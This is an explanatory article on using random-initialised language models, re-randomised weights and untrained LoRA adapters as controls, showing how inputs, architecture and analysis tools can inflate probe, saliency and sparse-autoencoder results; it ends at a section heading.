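# Random-initialised models and untrained adapters as controls in studies of what training teaches a model

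## Why a result above chance may owe nothing to training

Many papers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, claim that a language model learned a representation of something, such as grammar or geography, during training. The evidence is usually a score that is compared with chance. A random-weight control is a stricter comparison. The researcher repeats the analysis on an untrained network of the same design or, if the claim concerns fine-tuning, with a random adapter in place of the trained one, and sometimes nearly all of the result remains.

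*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the field's statistics, gives a nearly minimal example. It runs 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with random numbers in place of the trained weights. The analysis averages the network's internal values over each sentence, breaks them at every layer into principal components (the directions along which they vary most), and correlates each component with whether the sentence is positive or negative. Some of the correlations are statistically significant at p < 0.05. A simple classifier fitted to the same internal values also predicts the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance.

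The paper's title refers to a brain-imaging experiment reported in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009). The researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what those people were feeling. At an uncorrected threshold of p < 0.001, 16 of 8,064 voxels (the small cubes that make up a scan) responded to the photographs, but none did after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

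The analogy fits the correlations better than it fits the classifier. When many layers and components are tested, one in twenty passes at p < 0.05 on pure noise. A standard correction for multiple comparisons would remove these false positives, and the paper calls this the easy case. The classifier's success is harder to dismiss because a random network, unlike a dead fish shown a photograph, does hold information about its input. Each word enters as a fixed vector, and an average over the sentence keeps a trace of which words occurred. Reviewers who dislike a film tend to use different words from those who like it, so this trace helps the classifier tell their reviews apart. Its score can therefore be real and repeatable, and pass any test against chance, without being evidence of what training taught the model.

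### Terms

A network's architecture specifies how many layers it has, how wide they are, and what operation each performs. Its weights are the numbers used in those operations, arranged in matrices. Training starts from an initialisation, a random draw of every weight under a rule that sets how widely the values vary, and then adjusts the weights over many updates. Developers often save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints.

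Activations are the values that a network computes for a particular input, using weights that stay the same across inputs. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, the embedding, for each. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, every layer then adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Random layers therefore add noise to the embedding but do not erase it.

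A random-initialised model has the same architecture as the trained model, but its weights have never been trained. The most literal example is the step-0 checkpoint, which contains the actual starting weights of a given run. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used the step-0 checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models, as well as a re-randomised model, which replaces each trained matrix with random draws of the same mean and variance. The choice between the two matters, and so do the details of the draw, which the next section covers. More generally, a null model is any system built without the mechanism in question. An artefact is a result that comes from the inputs, the architecture or the analysis, not from anything the model learned.

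Probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recur in these studies. A probe is a small classifier or regression fitted to activations to predict some property of the input, such as the tense of the main verb. An SAE is a network with one very wide hidden layer that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units at a time. Researchers treat each unit as a candidate feature of the model. In most of the experiments by Heap and colleagues, the hidden layer was 64 times as wide as the activation vector, with 32 units active at a time.

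An adapter, finally, is a small trainable addition to a frozen model. The common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. For a frozen weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, it learns a change

ΔW = (α/r)BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a scaling constant. The rank r is small, so the change costs little. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 adjusts about 131,000, or 0.8% as many.

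### Four sources of a positive result

An above-chance score may come from the inputs, the architecture, the analysis method or training, and usually comes from a mixture of these.

Input structure is the most underrated source of above-chance results. *What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) presents ten probing tasks, one of which is to identify the tense of a sentence's main verb. No target verb form appears in both the training and test sets, so a classifier cannot memorise the answers. A classifier that only counts words, without a neural network, still reached 77.7%, where guessing gives 50%. It could do this because in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence, so the other verbs indicate the answer. A probe on any network that preserves information about its input words will benefit from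 this redundancy. Pretrained token embeddings also count as input structure, since the layers under study did not create the information in them.

The architecture can produce structure without having learned any. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, work through a tiny case: an image network with a single 3 by 3 filter w, units that pass on positive values only, and an output that sums them all. The gradient of the output with respect to the pixel at position (i, j) is

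Σₖ Σₗ a(i+k, j+l) · w(k, l), with k and l running from −1 to 1,

where a is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off. So the gradient at a pixel depends on nothing except which of the nine units around it are on. Across a patch of even colour that pattern is constant, and at an edge it changes. A picture of the gradient therefore outlines the objects in the image, whatever numbers happen to be in the filter. In language models the corresponding question is whether random layers merely preserve the sparse structure of text or add some of their own. Heap and colleagues show with toy models that both are plausible and leave open which one accounts for their results.

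A flexible method can also produce a result above chance. A classifier with a longer input vector has more numbers to adjust, so it can fit more. *No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) demonstrates this on a task that sorts questions by type. A classifier on the average of a question's word vectors, 300 numbers long, scored 81.5%. Multiplying the word vectors by an untrained random matrix, to make vectors of 4,096 numbers, raised the score to 88.8%. Wieting and Kiela conclude that a 4,096-dimensional encoder should be compared with a 4,096-dimensional random baseline, because comparing it with the shorter vector makes it look better than it is. Causal tests have a similar problem whenever they include a search for the best way to line up a hypothesis with a network's internals.

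Only the part of a score that remains after subtracting the contributions of the input, the architecture and the fitted tool can count as learned. A chance baseline subtracts none of these, because guessing uses no input, architecture or fitted tool. The gap between chance and the observed score therefore includes all three contributions as well as anything learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that a random-guessing baseline conflates what the model computes with what its input already contained.

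Running a randomly initialised model of the same architecture on the same text holds input structure and architecture fixed. If chance is 50%, the random model scores 70% and the trained model scores 74%, then input structure and architecture can account for most of the trained model's margin over chance, and the claim about training has to rest on the remaining four points. The random model can keep the trained embeddings or draw new ones. Both choices are legitimate, but they answer different questions. If it keeps them, whatever the embeddings learned counts as input. If it draws new ones, that learning counts as part of what training contributed.

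Comparing a trained network with a randomly initialised one only partly controls for the probe's flexibility. Even with the same data and settings, a flexible probe may extract more from one network's activations than from the other's, or score so high on both that no difference can show. Checking for these problems requires separate controls on the probe itself.

### The weight-randomisation test for saliency maps

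The practice of rerunning an analysis on random weights became well known through image classifiers. A saliency map shades each pixel of an image by its importance to the classifier's output. In 2018 there were many ways to compute one, and people tended to prefer whichever gave the most convincing pictures. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the pictures depended on the network. They took an ImageNet photograph classifier and several smaller networks for digits and clothing, and replaced the trained weights with random ones. In one version they worked down from the output layer until every layer was random. In another they randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others trained. In a separate test they shuffled the training labels and trained a network to over 95% accuracy on them.

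Plain gradients and GradCAM, a coarser method that works from the last convolutional layer, both passed because their maps changed when the weights did. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network and produces unusually crisp images, failed. Its maps hardly changed however much of the network the experimenters randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM, also failed. Integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, fell in between. The bird in the photograph was still visible in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the pattern of which pixels counted for the prediction and which against it was no longer related to the original map.

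In *A Note About*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who both helped develop the integrated gradients method, objected to an earlier workshop version of the work. The workshop paper had dropped the signs of the attributions and compared maps by rank correlation over all pixels. Nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black, and integrated gradients assign exactly zero to black pixels for any network, so two maps agree on most of the image regardless of training. When Sundararajan and Taly restored the signs, the correlation between maps from trained and random networks fell to zero. Without signs, but over the non-black pixels only, it was about 0.4. They calculated that two random vectors multiplied by the same image would give a correlation of 0.424, so the remaining similarity came from the image used in both maps.

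Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, criticised the choice of task. A digit image contains only a digit, so a good map of a trained network and a poor map of a random one will both highlight it. They built tasks in which the correct maps for the two networks should differ. In one, each image was a pair, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation, the best-known method to fail the 2018 checks, passed this one. Its maps highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves of the image for the random one.

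The scoring also favoured noisy maps. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise gets close to the best possible score under the standard measure of image similarity, because noise never resembles anything. This helps to explain why gradient maps, which are noisy, did so well. Binder and colleagues also found that randomising from the top leaves much of the network working as before. Strong activations in the intact lower layers still dominate the output, and where skip connections carry signals past a layer, randomising that layer may barely alter the predictions. In a 34-layer network with skip connections, the class scores before and after were clearly correlated. A faithful map ought to stay similar when the network changes so little, but it would score worse for doing so. When Binder and colleagues instead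 blurred parts of the image and checked whether the prediction changed, guided backpropagation did better than the plain gradient.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two fixes. The first averages each map over 50 slightly perturbed copies of the image before comparing maps, to remove noise. On one network, this reduced the largest gap between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on the similarity scale. The second randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the map becomes. No method consistently scored best on this second measure. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found again that methods which leave the gradients unmodified respond to random weights.

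So the verdict on particular methods, especially guided backpropagation, has not held up well, but the premise has. None of these critics defends an explanation that stays the same whatever the weights are. They object that the similarity measure rewarded noise, that trained and random networks ought to agree on the task, and that the network was only partly random. All of these problems can arise just as easily with language models.

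### Random encoders in early probing work

Language researchers came to the same control through work on sentence encoders, networks that turn a sentence into a single vector. Around 2018 they were training these encoders and judging them by how well simple classifiers did on the vectors. The encoders that Conneau and colleagues probed included some with random weights, which combine trained word vectors in an arbitrary but fixed way. Earlier results with such encoders had been good enough for some researchers to say that the architecture itself suits sentences.

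Wieting and Kiela then tuned the random encoders properly, and their results on short film reviews show roughly how much each component adds to accuracy. Guessing between positive and negative gives about 50%, averaging the word vectors gives 77.3%, and the best random encoder gives 78.1%. InferSent, a leading encoder trained on a large set of hand-labelled sentence pairs, reached 79.7% when they trained it themselves on the same kind of word vectors. (Its published figure was higher, 81.1%, with a non-standard treatment of padding.) Of the nearly 30 points above chance, then, about 27 were available from the word vectors, a little under one came from random mixing, and 1.6 came from training the encoder. Across ten tasks, InferSent beat the best random encoder by 1.7 points on average. SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train, scored 0.4 points below the best random encoder, though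 Wieting and Kiela note that it used older word vectors and that the comparison is not quite fair to it.

These results show that most of the learning was in the word vectors, which were trained on a great deal of text, and not that learning is unnecessary. The papers that introduced the encoders made claims about the encoders, so the relevant number was 1.6, not 30.

Even with a control, a probe score cannot establish that a network uses the information the probe recovers. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on versions of a task that could not depend on a given linguistic property. Probes still recovered the property above the majority baseline, even when the word vectors started out random.

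### The same problem in fine-tuning

Claims about fine-tuning usually rest on a change in behaviour. Suppose a team trains an adapter on a narrow set of documents, attaches it to a chat model, and finds that the model now refuses fewer harmful requests. The team would naturally compare this with the behaviour of the same model without the adapter, and conclude that the documents taught the model to refuse less.

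An adapter changes a layer's computation whatever it was trained on. For an input x, a layer that used to compute Wx now computes Wx + (α/r)BAx. Unless the added term is zero, later layers receive slightly different inputs from those they were trained on. Refusal may be fragile enough that any modest disturbance would weaken it. Comparison with the bare model cannot detect this, because the bare model lacks both the adapter's learned content and the disturbance. Comparing a probe with chance cannot detect the effect of input structure for the same reason.

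The counterpart of the random-initialised model is an untrained adapter, which has random weights. A size-matched one has the same rank, placement and parameter count as the trained adapter, and a norm-matched one also changes the model's weights by the same amount. If an untrained adapter reduces refusals as much as the trained one, the reduction cannot be attributed to the training documents. Comparison with an untrained adapter does not show whether training on any text would have had the same effect. Testing that requires a wrong-target adapter, trained with the same recipe on scrambled, reversed or unrelated data.

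A newly initialised adapter from a standard LoRA library does not work as the untrained control. The usual initialisation sets the matrix B to zero, so the update BA is also zero and the model behaves exactly as it would without the adapter.

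## Building a randomly initialised copy of a model

Researchers can make an untrained copy of a whole model in several ways, which produce quite different networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several null models that are easy to build, and recommends that researchers report which one they used, because each helps answer a different question.

*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) uses small language models to predict recorded brain responses to language, and calls its random-weight models a matched reference, not a permutation null. Comparing a trained model with a random-weight one tests whether training improves the prediction beyond what the architecture, the tokeniser and the fitted readout already achieve. A permutation null instead shuffles the pairing between stimuli and responses to test whether the model predicts anything at all.

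### Starting weights and fresh draws

The easiest way to get an untrained copy of a model is to use one that the developer has already released. The model card for *pythia 70m* lists 154 checkpoints for each Pythia model: step 0, ten early ones at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Comparing the trained model with its step-0 checkpoint tests whether this particular training run produced the result.

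Each training run has only one step-0 checkpoint, but some of the smaller Pythia sizes have more than one because the developers retrained them from other seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a random draw). For example, EleutherAI's *pythia 160m seed1* has its own step-0 checkpoint.

Most developers release no starting weights, so the researcher has to build the architecture from its configuration file and let the initialiser set the weights. This removes everything learned, including the embeddings, and can be repeated with as many seeds as the computing budget allows. It tests whether the trained model differs from a typical untrained network of the same design. A new seed does give a new sample. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that when about 2,500 pairs of independently initialised models were run on 10,000 random inputs, the correlations between their outputs followed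 a bell curve centred on zero.

The catch is that the initialiser in a public library may not be the one the developer used. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user, jacobpfau, in *Model init does not correspond to paper's (and pre-trained weights') initialization scheme*, reported that the site's code for the Pythia architecture initialises weights very differently from EleutherAI's own code, and that EleutherAI's scheme worked far better on the user's data. The size of such a mismatch can depend on the model. One rule in EleutherAI's training code sets the standard deviation of the weights to

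σ = √(2/(5d))

where d is the width of the residual stream. That gives 0.028 at a width of 512 and 0.0099 at a width of 4,096. A flat default of 0.02 would then have about half the intended variance in the narrow model and about four times the intended variance in the wide one. A study that compared model sizes with the flat default would mix up the effect of size with the effect of a wrong initialiser.

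### Re-randomising at the trained scale

Heap and colleagues analysed five versions of each Pythia model, including the trained model, its step-0 checkpoint and a version they call "re-randomized incl. embeddings". For that version, they replaced the entries of the weight matrices, including the embedding matrices, with independent draws from a normal distribution.

If a trained matrix has N entries with mean m and variance s², the entries of its copy are drawn at random from a distribution with the same mean and variance, so the expected sum of squares stays at N(m² + s²). The copy keeps the matrix's overall magnitude but loses the arrangement of its entries. It therefore tests whether a network with weights as large as the trained ones, but in no learned order, would give the same result.

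A re-randomised copy can have smaller activations than the trained network even when the norms of their weights match. A trained matrix usually stretches some directions of its input much more than others, and real activations tend to lie along the directions it stretches most. A matrix of independent draws stretches its input more evenly, so it amplifies those activations less.

The fourth version, "re-randomized excl. embeddings", keeps the trained embedding and unembedding matrices and redraws the rest (the unembedding turns the final activations into scores for the next token). It is the stricter control for a claim about the layers. In its test for geographic knowledge, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* redraws only the transformer blocks of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, because a trained vector for a place name already contains some information about where the place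 is. If a study runs both versions, the difference between their scores shows how much depends on trained embeddings.

### Changing one part of the trained model

Some claims are about a single layer, for example that block 12 computes the subject of a sentence. To test such a claim, the researcher can re-initialise only that block's attention and feed-forward matrices and leave the rest of the network trained. Activations before the block must then match the trained model's exactly, which is a convenient way to check the code. Activations after it show what happens without the block's learned weights.

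A large drop is hard to interpret because a random block both removes a learned computation and adds noise that the later blocks were not trained on. Deleting the block's output is a useful comparison because it adds no noise. A small drop is also ambiguous, because signals can bypass the randomised layer. Binder and colleagues found that skip connections carry signals past it in image networks, and the residual stream does the same in a transformer.

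A random rotation leaves the weights alone. The researcher records the activations at one layer and multiplies each vector h by a random orthogonal matrix Q, which preserves all lengths and angles. (Filling a square matrix with normal draws and orthogonalising its columns gives one.) All the information survives, but no longer in the original coordinates. For a linear probe with weights w this makes no difference, because

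w · h = (Qw) · (Qh)

and the probe only has to learn Qw where it would have learned w. Rotation is therefore no use as a null model for an ordinary linear probe, which will score the same before and after.

Rotating the activations is the right control for claims about single neurons or coordinates. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, detect concepts from the signs of individual residual-stream coordinates. If such a method worked equally well after a rotation, the original coordinates would have no special role. The rotation has to act on a recorded copy of the activations, because rotating them inside the running model would scramble the input to every later layer.

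The last construction, which Heap and colleagues call the control, is the fifth version in their set. It keeps the trained weights but replaces each token's embedding with fresh noise from a standard normal distribution every time the token occurs. The word "bank" then has a different vector at each occurrence, so the network's input contains no information about which words were in the text. Heap and colleagues expected automatic explanations of features to score at chance on this version, and it serves as a lower baseline. If an analysis finds word-related features in it, the analysis is at fault.

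The floor preserves token positions, so a probe for position could still succeed. Its standard normal noise also has a variance of 1, which may be far from the variance of the trained embeddings. Noise with the same mean and variance as those embeddings would be a cleaner replacement.

| Construction | Keeps | Destroys | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-0 checkpoint | Architecture, the run's actual starting weights | Everything the run learned, including changes in weight size | Did this training run produce the result? |
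| Fresh draw from the model's initialiser | Architecture, intended starting scale | Everything learned, and the run's particular seed | Does the trained model differ from a typical untrained one? |
| Re-randomised, all matrices | Architecture, mean and variance of each matrix | Arrangement of the weights | Would weights of the trained size suffice? |
| Re-randomised, trained embeddings kept | The same, plus learned token vectors | What the layers learned | Do the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
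| One block re-initialised | All other trained weights | What that block learned | Does the result depend on that block? |
| Random rotation at one layer | All linear information, lengths and angles | Alignment with individual coordinates | Are particular neurons or coordinates special? |
| Noise in place of token embeddings | Trained weights, token positions | Which word is which | What does the analysis return without word identity? |

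### Why the scale of the weights matters

Suppose that a matrix has independent entries with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and that its input has n entries with mean square q. Each entry of the output then has variance

nσ²q

so the output variance grows with the square of σ. If the trained weights have a standard deviation of 0.03 and the initial ones 0.02, the trained matrix multiplies the output variance by (0.03/0.02)² = 2.25, even if its entries are otherwise pure noise. Two such matrices in succession, with no normalisation between them, multiply it by about 5.1. The same factor applies to attention scores, each of which is a product of a query and a key that come from separate matrices. Larger scores make attention concentrate on fewer tokens.

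A transformer's normalisation layers do not solve this problem. They rescale the vector that enters each block, but the block's output is added to the residual stream at whatever size it has. If an embedding has variance 1 and each of 24 layers adds an independent output with variance 0.1, the total variance is 3.4, and the embedding supplies 29% of it. If every layer's output variance is 2.25 times as large, the total rises to 6.4 and the embedding's share falls to 16%. A probe would probably recover word identity less accurately from the network with the larger layer outputs, although neither network has learned anything.

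A step-0 model can therefore differ from the trained one in activation size alone, which directly affects the results of some tools. A ridge probe, for instance, penalises large weights. Small activations need larger weights, so the same penalty constrains the probe more. Standardising the activations before fitting removes this effect, but it cannot restore the balance between the embedding and the layers' outputs.

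For this reason, Heap and colleagues re-randomised the weights in a way that preserved their norms. On their measures, the re-randomised models were closer to the trained model than the step-0 checkpoint was, especially in the L1 norm (a sum of absolute values) for the larger models. They conjecture that weight norms differ greatly between the start and end of training, but they did not test this by, for example, rescaling the step-0 weights to the trained norms.

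### An example of declared choices

*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete specification of its untrained models. It compares eight trained models from five architecture families with 156 untrained runs, each identified by its architecture, initialisation family, scale σ and seed. It describes each document, at each layer, by two numbers. The first is the distance between the document's average activation and that of other documents, relative to the spread among its own tokens. The second is the effective number of directions in which its tokens vary.

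In every untrained run they redraw only the parameters inside the transformer blocks. The input embedding and the final normalisation keep their trained values. There are two families:

- In family F, the matrices come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ², the normalisation gains are 1 and the biases are 0. (A gain is the learned factor by which a normalisation layer multiplies each coordinate.)
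- In family G, every parameter in the blocks comes from that distribution, including the gains.

Family F covers nine scales from 0.005 to 0.2, and family G covers eight from 0.02 to 1. They ran all eight architectures with seeds 41, 42 and 43 at three of these settings, and made six runs at each of the others. They note that 0.02 is the Hugging Face default for these architectures, and that they obtained it for the Qwen 3.5 models by calling the model's own initialiser. Both families use the same random numbers, with a separate seed for each block, so a difference between F and G at the same scale comes from the recipe and not from the random draw.

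The untrained model's representations depended on the scale σ of its random weights. At small σ, the tokens of a document mostly became nearly identical as they passed through the layers, while at large σ, different documents mostly became indistinguishable from one another. The change occurred between 0.014 and 0.04 in family F, a range that includes the usual default of 0.02, and between 0.17 and 0.3 in family G. Arithmetic explains some of the difference between the families, since a gain of about 0.2 followed by weights with standard deviation 0.2 has roughly the same effect as a gain of 1 followed by weights with standard deviation 0.04.

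Of the 156 runs, 58 ended mainly on the first side, 90 on the second and 8 in the region that the trained models occupy. These counts depend on which scales Song and colleagues chose to sample, so they do not measure how common each outcome is among untrained models in general. But they show that someone who ran only one scale could have described untrained transformers as collapsing or as noisy, depending on the scale, and had good data to support either description.

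The step-0 checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, which was constructed differently, gave yet another result, with 89% of its late-layer measurements inside the trained region. Song and colleagues still class it as untrained, which they could not have done from position alone, because its activations kept drifting in one direction from layer to layer and only happened to be crossing that region.

None of the paper's randomly initialised models match the scale of the trained weights matrix by matrix, so the paper cannot show how such a model would perform.

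### Checks and common errors

The loss is the quickest check on a default draw. A model that gives equal probability to all V tokens in its vocabulary has a loss of ln V, which is 10.83 nats for 50,304 tokens (a nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms). Random scores are not exactly equal, and if they have variance v the expected loss is about

ln V + v/2

If the output matrix has a standard deviation of 0.02 and the final vector is normalised to unit variance, the logit variance v is 0.0004 times the width. The expected loss is then about 10.9 nats at a width of 512 and 11.6 at a width of 4,096, so a loss somewhat above ln V (here 10.8) is normal. A loss clearly below ln V on ordinary text means that some trained weights remain in the model.

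The check does not carry over to re-randomised models or to models with trained embeddings, where the scores can be large and wrong. Heap and colleagues report a very poor loss for all their randomised versions, and point out that one common measure of SAE quality, how much of the model's loss survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, makes sense only for the trained model. For these constructions it is better to correlate each new matrix with the trained one, entry by entry. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, chance correlations are around 0.0002, so even 0.01 would point to a mistake. (A step-0 checkpoint may fail this test legitimately, because training started from those very numbers.)

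Many models have tied embeddings, meaning they use a single matrix both to look up input tokens and to score output tokens. A script that gives each role its own new matrix produces a copy whose architecture differs from the trained model's. Keeping the trained input embedding also keeps the trained output matrix, even if the researcher meant to randomise it.

Normalisation gains normally start at 1, but it is easy to overwrite them by mistake with a loop that fills every parameter with draws of standard deviation 0.02. The signal into each block then shrinks about fifty-fold. The result is family G at σ = 0.02, which is a legitimate choice only if the researcher intended it and says so.

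A loop over parameters also skips buffers, the stored values that a framework does not treat as parameters. Buffers that are part of the model's design, such as the frequencies that encode token position, should stay unchanged. Buffers that hold statistics from the training data, such as the running averages in batch normalisation (used in some image and audio networks), need to be reset.

Relying on a single seed is the most common weakness in published controls. Nalagatla and colleagues ran their random-weight control on three models with one seed, 42. Heap and colleagues estimated uncertainty from five seeds, but only for their smallest model. An appendix to *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) shows how misleading one seed can be. Its control switches off a random set of attention heads in a trained model rather than using a wholly random network, but the sampling problem is the same. In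 Pythia 1B, the first seed gave a score of 36.05%, against a baseline of 4.05%. Eight more seeds averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. In OLMo 1B, the seeds differed by only about one percentage point, and the first seed gave the median score. One seed per model would not have revealed this difference. The number of seeds a study needs depends on the planned test.

The rest of the pipeline has to be identical for both models, including the tokeniser, the prompts with their formatting and truncation, and the rule for averaging over tokens. Even an identical rule can affect the two models differently. Song and colleagues drop any token whose activation norm exceeds eight times the document's median, to remove the extreme activations that trained models develop at a few positions. An untrained model may have none, so the rule could remove more tokens for one model than for the other,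 and the number removed for each is worth reporting.

Comparing the two models at the layer where the trained model scores best favours the trained model, because its score is the highest of several and the random model's is not. Researchers can avoid this by choosing each model's best layer on separate validation data, or by fixing the layer beforehand. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* fixes the layer beforehand for its primary results.

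### Which to build first

If the developer has released a step-0 checkpoint, it should be the first control used. It is the exact starting point of the training that the claim is about, it only has to be downloaded, and it rules out most of the construction errors above. Otherwise, the best substitute is a new model initialised with the developer's documented initialiser, with its loss checked against the expected value. If the analysis gives the same result on this control as on the trained model, the result cannot support a claim about learning, and there is little point in building a more elaborate control.

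If the trained model does better, its advantage may come from the size of its weights. The second model to build is therefore one with re-randomised weights that match the means and variances of the trained weights. Testing a claim that the layers compute something also requires a random model with the trained embeddings, because an advantage over a fully random model could come entirely from the token vectors. Block re-initialisation and rotation are worth the effort only when the claim is about a particular block or particular coordinates.

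## Probes and sparse autoencoders run on random models

Probing studies usually compare a trained model with guessing. An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* instead compares it with 100 random models on three standard probing tasks. In sentiment analysis, the trained model's advantage is no longer statistically detectable. In the other two tasks, the advantage shrinks and remains only in some layers.

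### Three probing tasks

For sentiment, the researchers took 1,000 sentences from IMDb and averaged BERT's activations over each sentence, layer by layer. They fitted a linear probe to each layer and scored it by ten-fold cross-validation, testing on each tenth of the data after fitting to the rest. They repeated the analysis on 100 random re-initialisations of BERT. Every trained layer did much better than chance, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random models. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a layer counts as indistinguishable when five or more of the 100 random models score at least as well.

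BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random models grew in the later layers, and a larger sample might have shown a clear difference between them, because an accuracy measured on 1,000 sentences has a standard error of a little over one percentage point.

Part-of-speech tagging assigns each word its grammatical class. The researchers used 500 sentences of news text from the CoNLL-2003 dataset and fitted one logistic regression per layer to the vectors of individual tokens. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found, and only those layers scored significantly above the 100 random models. Even there, the effect was much smaller than in the comparison with the majority baseline, which always guesses the most common tag. The other layers also contain part-of-speech information, but most of it was available from the words themselves,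 since many English words nearly always take the same tag. BERT's middle layers can add context, which resolves cases where the word alone is ambiguous, such as whether "run" is a noun or a verb.

The third task concerns the claim that language models contain something like a map of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear probe can predict a place's latitude and longitude from a model's activations on its name. The researchers repeated the experiment on Pythia-160M, averaging the residual stream over the tokens of each name and fitting a ridge regression. They scored the probe by R², the share of the variation in held-out places' coordinates that it predicts. This time the 100 random models kept the trained embeddings, and only their transformer blocks were random.

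The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random blocks lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer. Trained blocks did slightly better than random ones through much of the network and clearly better in the final layers, where the gap was about 25 times the standard deviation among the random models. That multiple depends on how much the random models vary as well as on the size of the gap. For example, if their R² values had a standard deviation of 0.004, a gap of 25 standard deviations would be 0.1.

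Random blocks are also an easier baseline to beat than the embeddings. A network whose blocks did nothing would still have an R² of 0.45 at the last layer, 0.07 more than the random blocks, without computing any geography. A score above 0.38 therefore shows only that training made the blocks better than random ones, and a trained layer has to score above 0.45 to show that they add spatial information. A study of this kind should report both margins.

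In each of the three tasks, the trained model's score shows only that a linear probe can read the property from its activations. A claim that the network computes the property has to be based on how much that score exceeds the random model's.

### How word identity survives random layers

The sentiment result is easier to understand once the probe is written out. Suppose a sentence has n tokens with embeddings e₁ to eₙ. In a network that adds each layer's output to a running vector, the average activation at some later layer is the average embedding plus the average of everything the layers have added. A linear probe with weights v therefore computes

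(1/n) Σᵢ v · eᵢ + v · u

where u is the average of the added outputs. The first term is a weighted word count. Each word contributes the same amount, v · e, wherever it occurs, and the probe only has to find a v that makes "superb" contribute positively and "dreadful" negatively.

Drawing new embeddings does little to prevent this. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, and two random vectors of that length have a typical cosine similarity of about 1/√768, or 0.036. Changing v to suit one word therefore hardly disturbs the others. Nor are the added outputs pure noise. A random feed-forward block is still a fixed function of its input, so it gives similar outputs each time the same word comes in, and those outputs help to identify the word too. (BERT also rescales the running vector after each addition, which complicates the formula but does not remove the words.)

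Random embeddings do lose the similarity between words. If "superb" never occurs in the training folds, only a trained model gives the probe evidence that it resembles "excellent". Random networks should also do badly on questions that no weighted word count can answer, such as whether the two names in a sentence are the same. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a task of this type as a contrast, but none of its three experiments uses one.

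### Sparse autoencoders on random Pythia models

A probe tests for a property the researcher chose in advance, whereas an SAE produces its own list of features. Heap and colleagues tested whether this makes an SAE less likely to find things the model never learned. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they used the trained version, the three random versions and the noise control described in the previous section. They trained each SAE on 100 million tokens of web text from the RedPajama dataset. The smaller models had an SAE for every layer, the 1-billion-parameter model had one for every second layer, and the largest had one for every fourth.

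An SAE has too many features for people to examine by hand, so researchers use language models to explain and score them. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE. They gave Llama 3.1 70B passages that strongly activated a feature, and it wrote a short explanation of what the feature responds to. The same model was then tested on how well it could use the explanation to make predictions. In the main test, fuzzing, it judged whether the tokens marked in a passage were really the ones that activated the feature. In the second, detection, it judged only whether a passage contained any such token. Both tests are scored by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model ranks a true case above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

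In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing curves for the trained model and its random versions overlapped at many layers, while the noise control, which gives the same word a different vector each time, stayed near chance. Detection scores showed the same pattern. Measures of how well the SAE reconstructs the activations were less uniform, but the random models were still mostly closer to the trained model than to the control.

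The words "do not distinguish" in the paper's title somewhat overstate the results. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one, and the gap was narrower in larger models. The pattern held when Heap and colleagues varied the width of the SAE's hidden layer from 16 to 128 times that of the activation vector on one model, and when they increased the training data tenfold, to a billion tokens, on two others.

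One of their checks especially undermines the explanation score. They trained very small SAEs on Pythia-1B, with a hidden layer only twice as wide as the activation vector and four units active at a time. As expected, these rebuilt the activations much less well than the full-sized SAEs, but their features scored about as well on automatic explanation. The score did fall sharply in the later layers when the SAE had seen only a million tokens. But it seems to reflect mainly whether individual features are easy to describe, and a poor SAE can have many features that are.

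### What the explanation scores leave out

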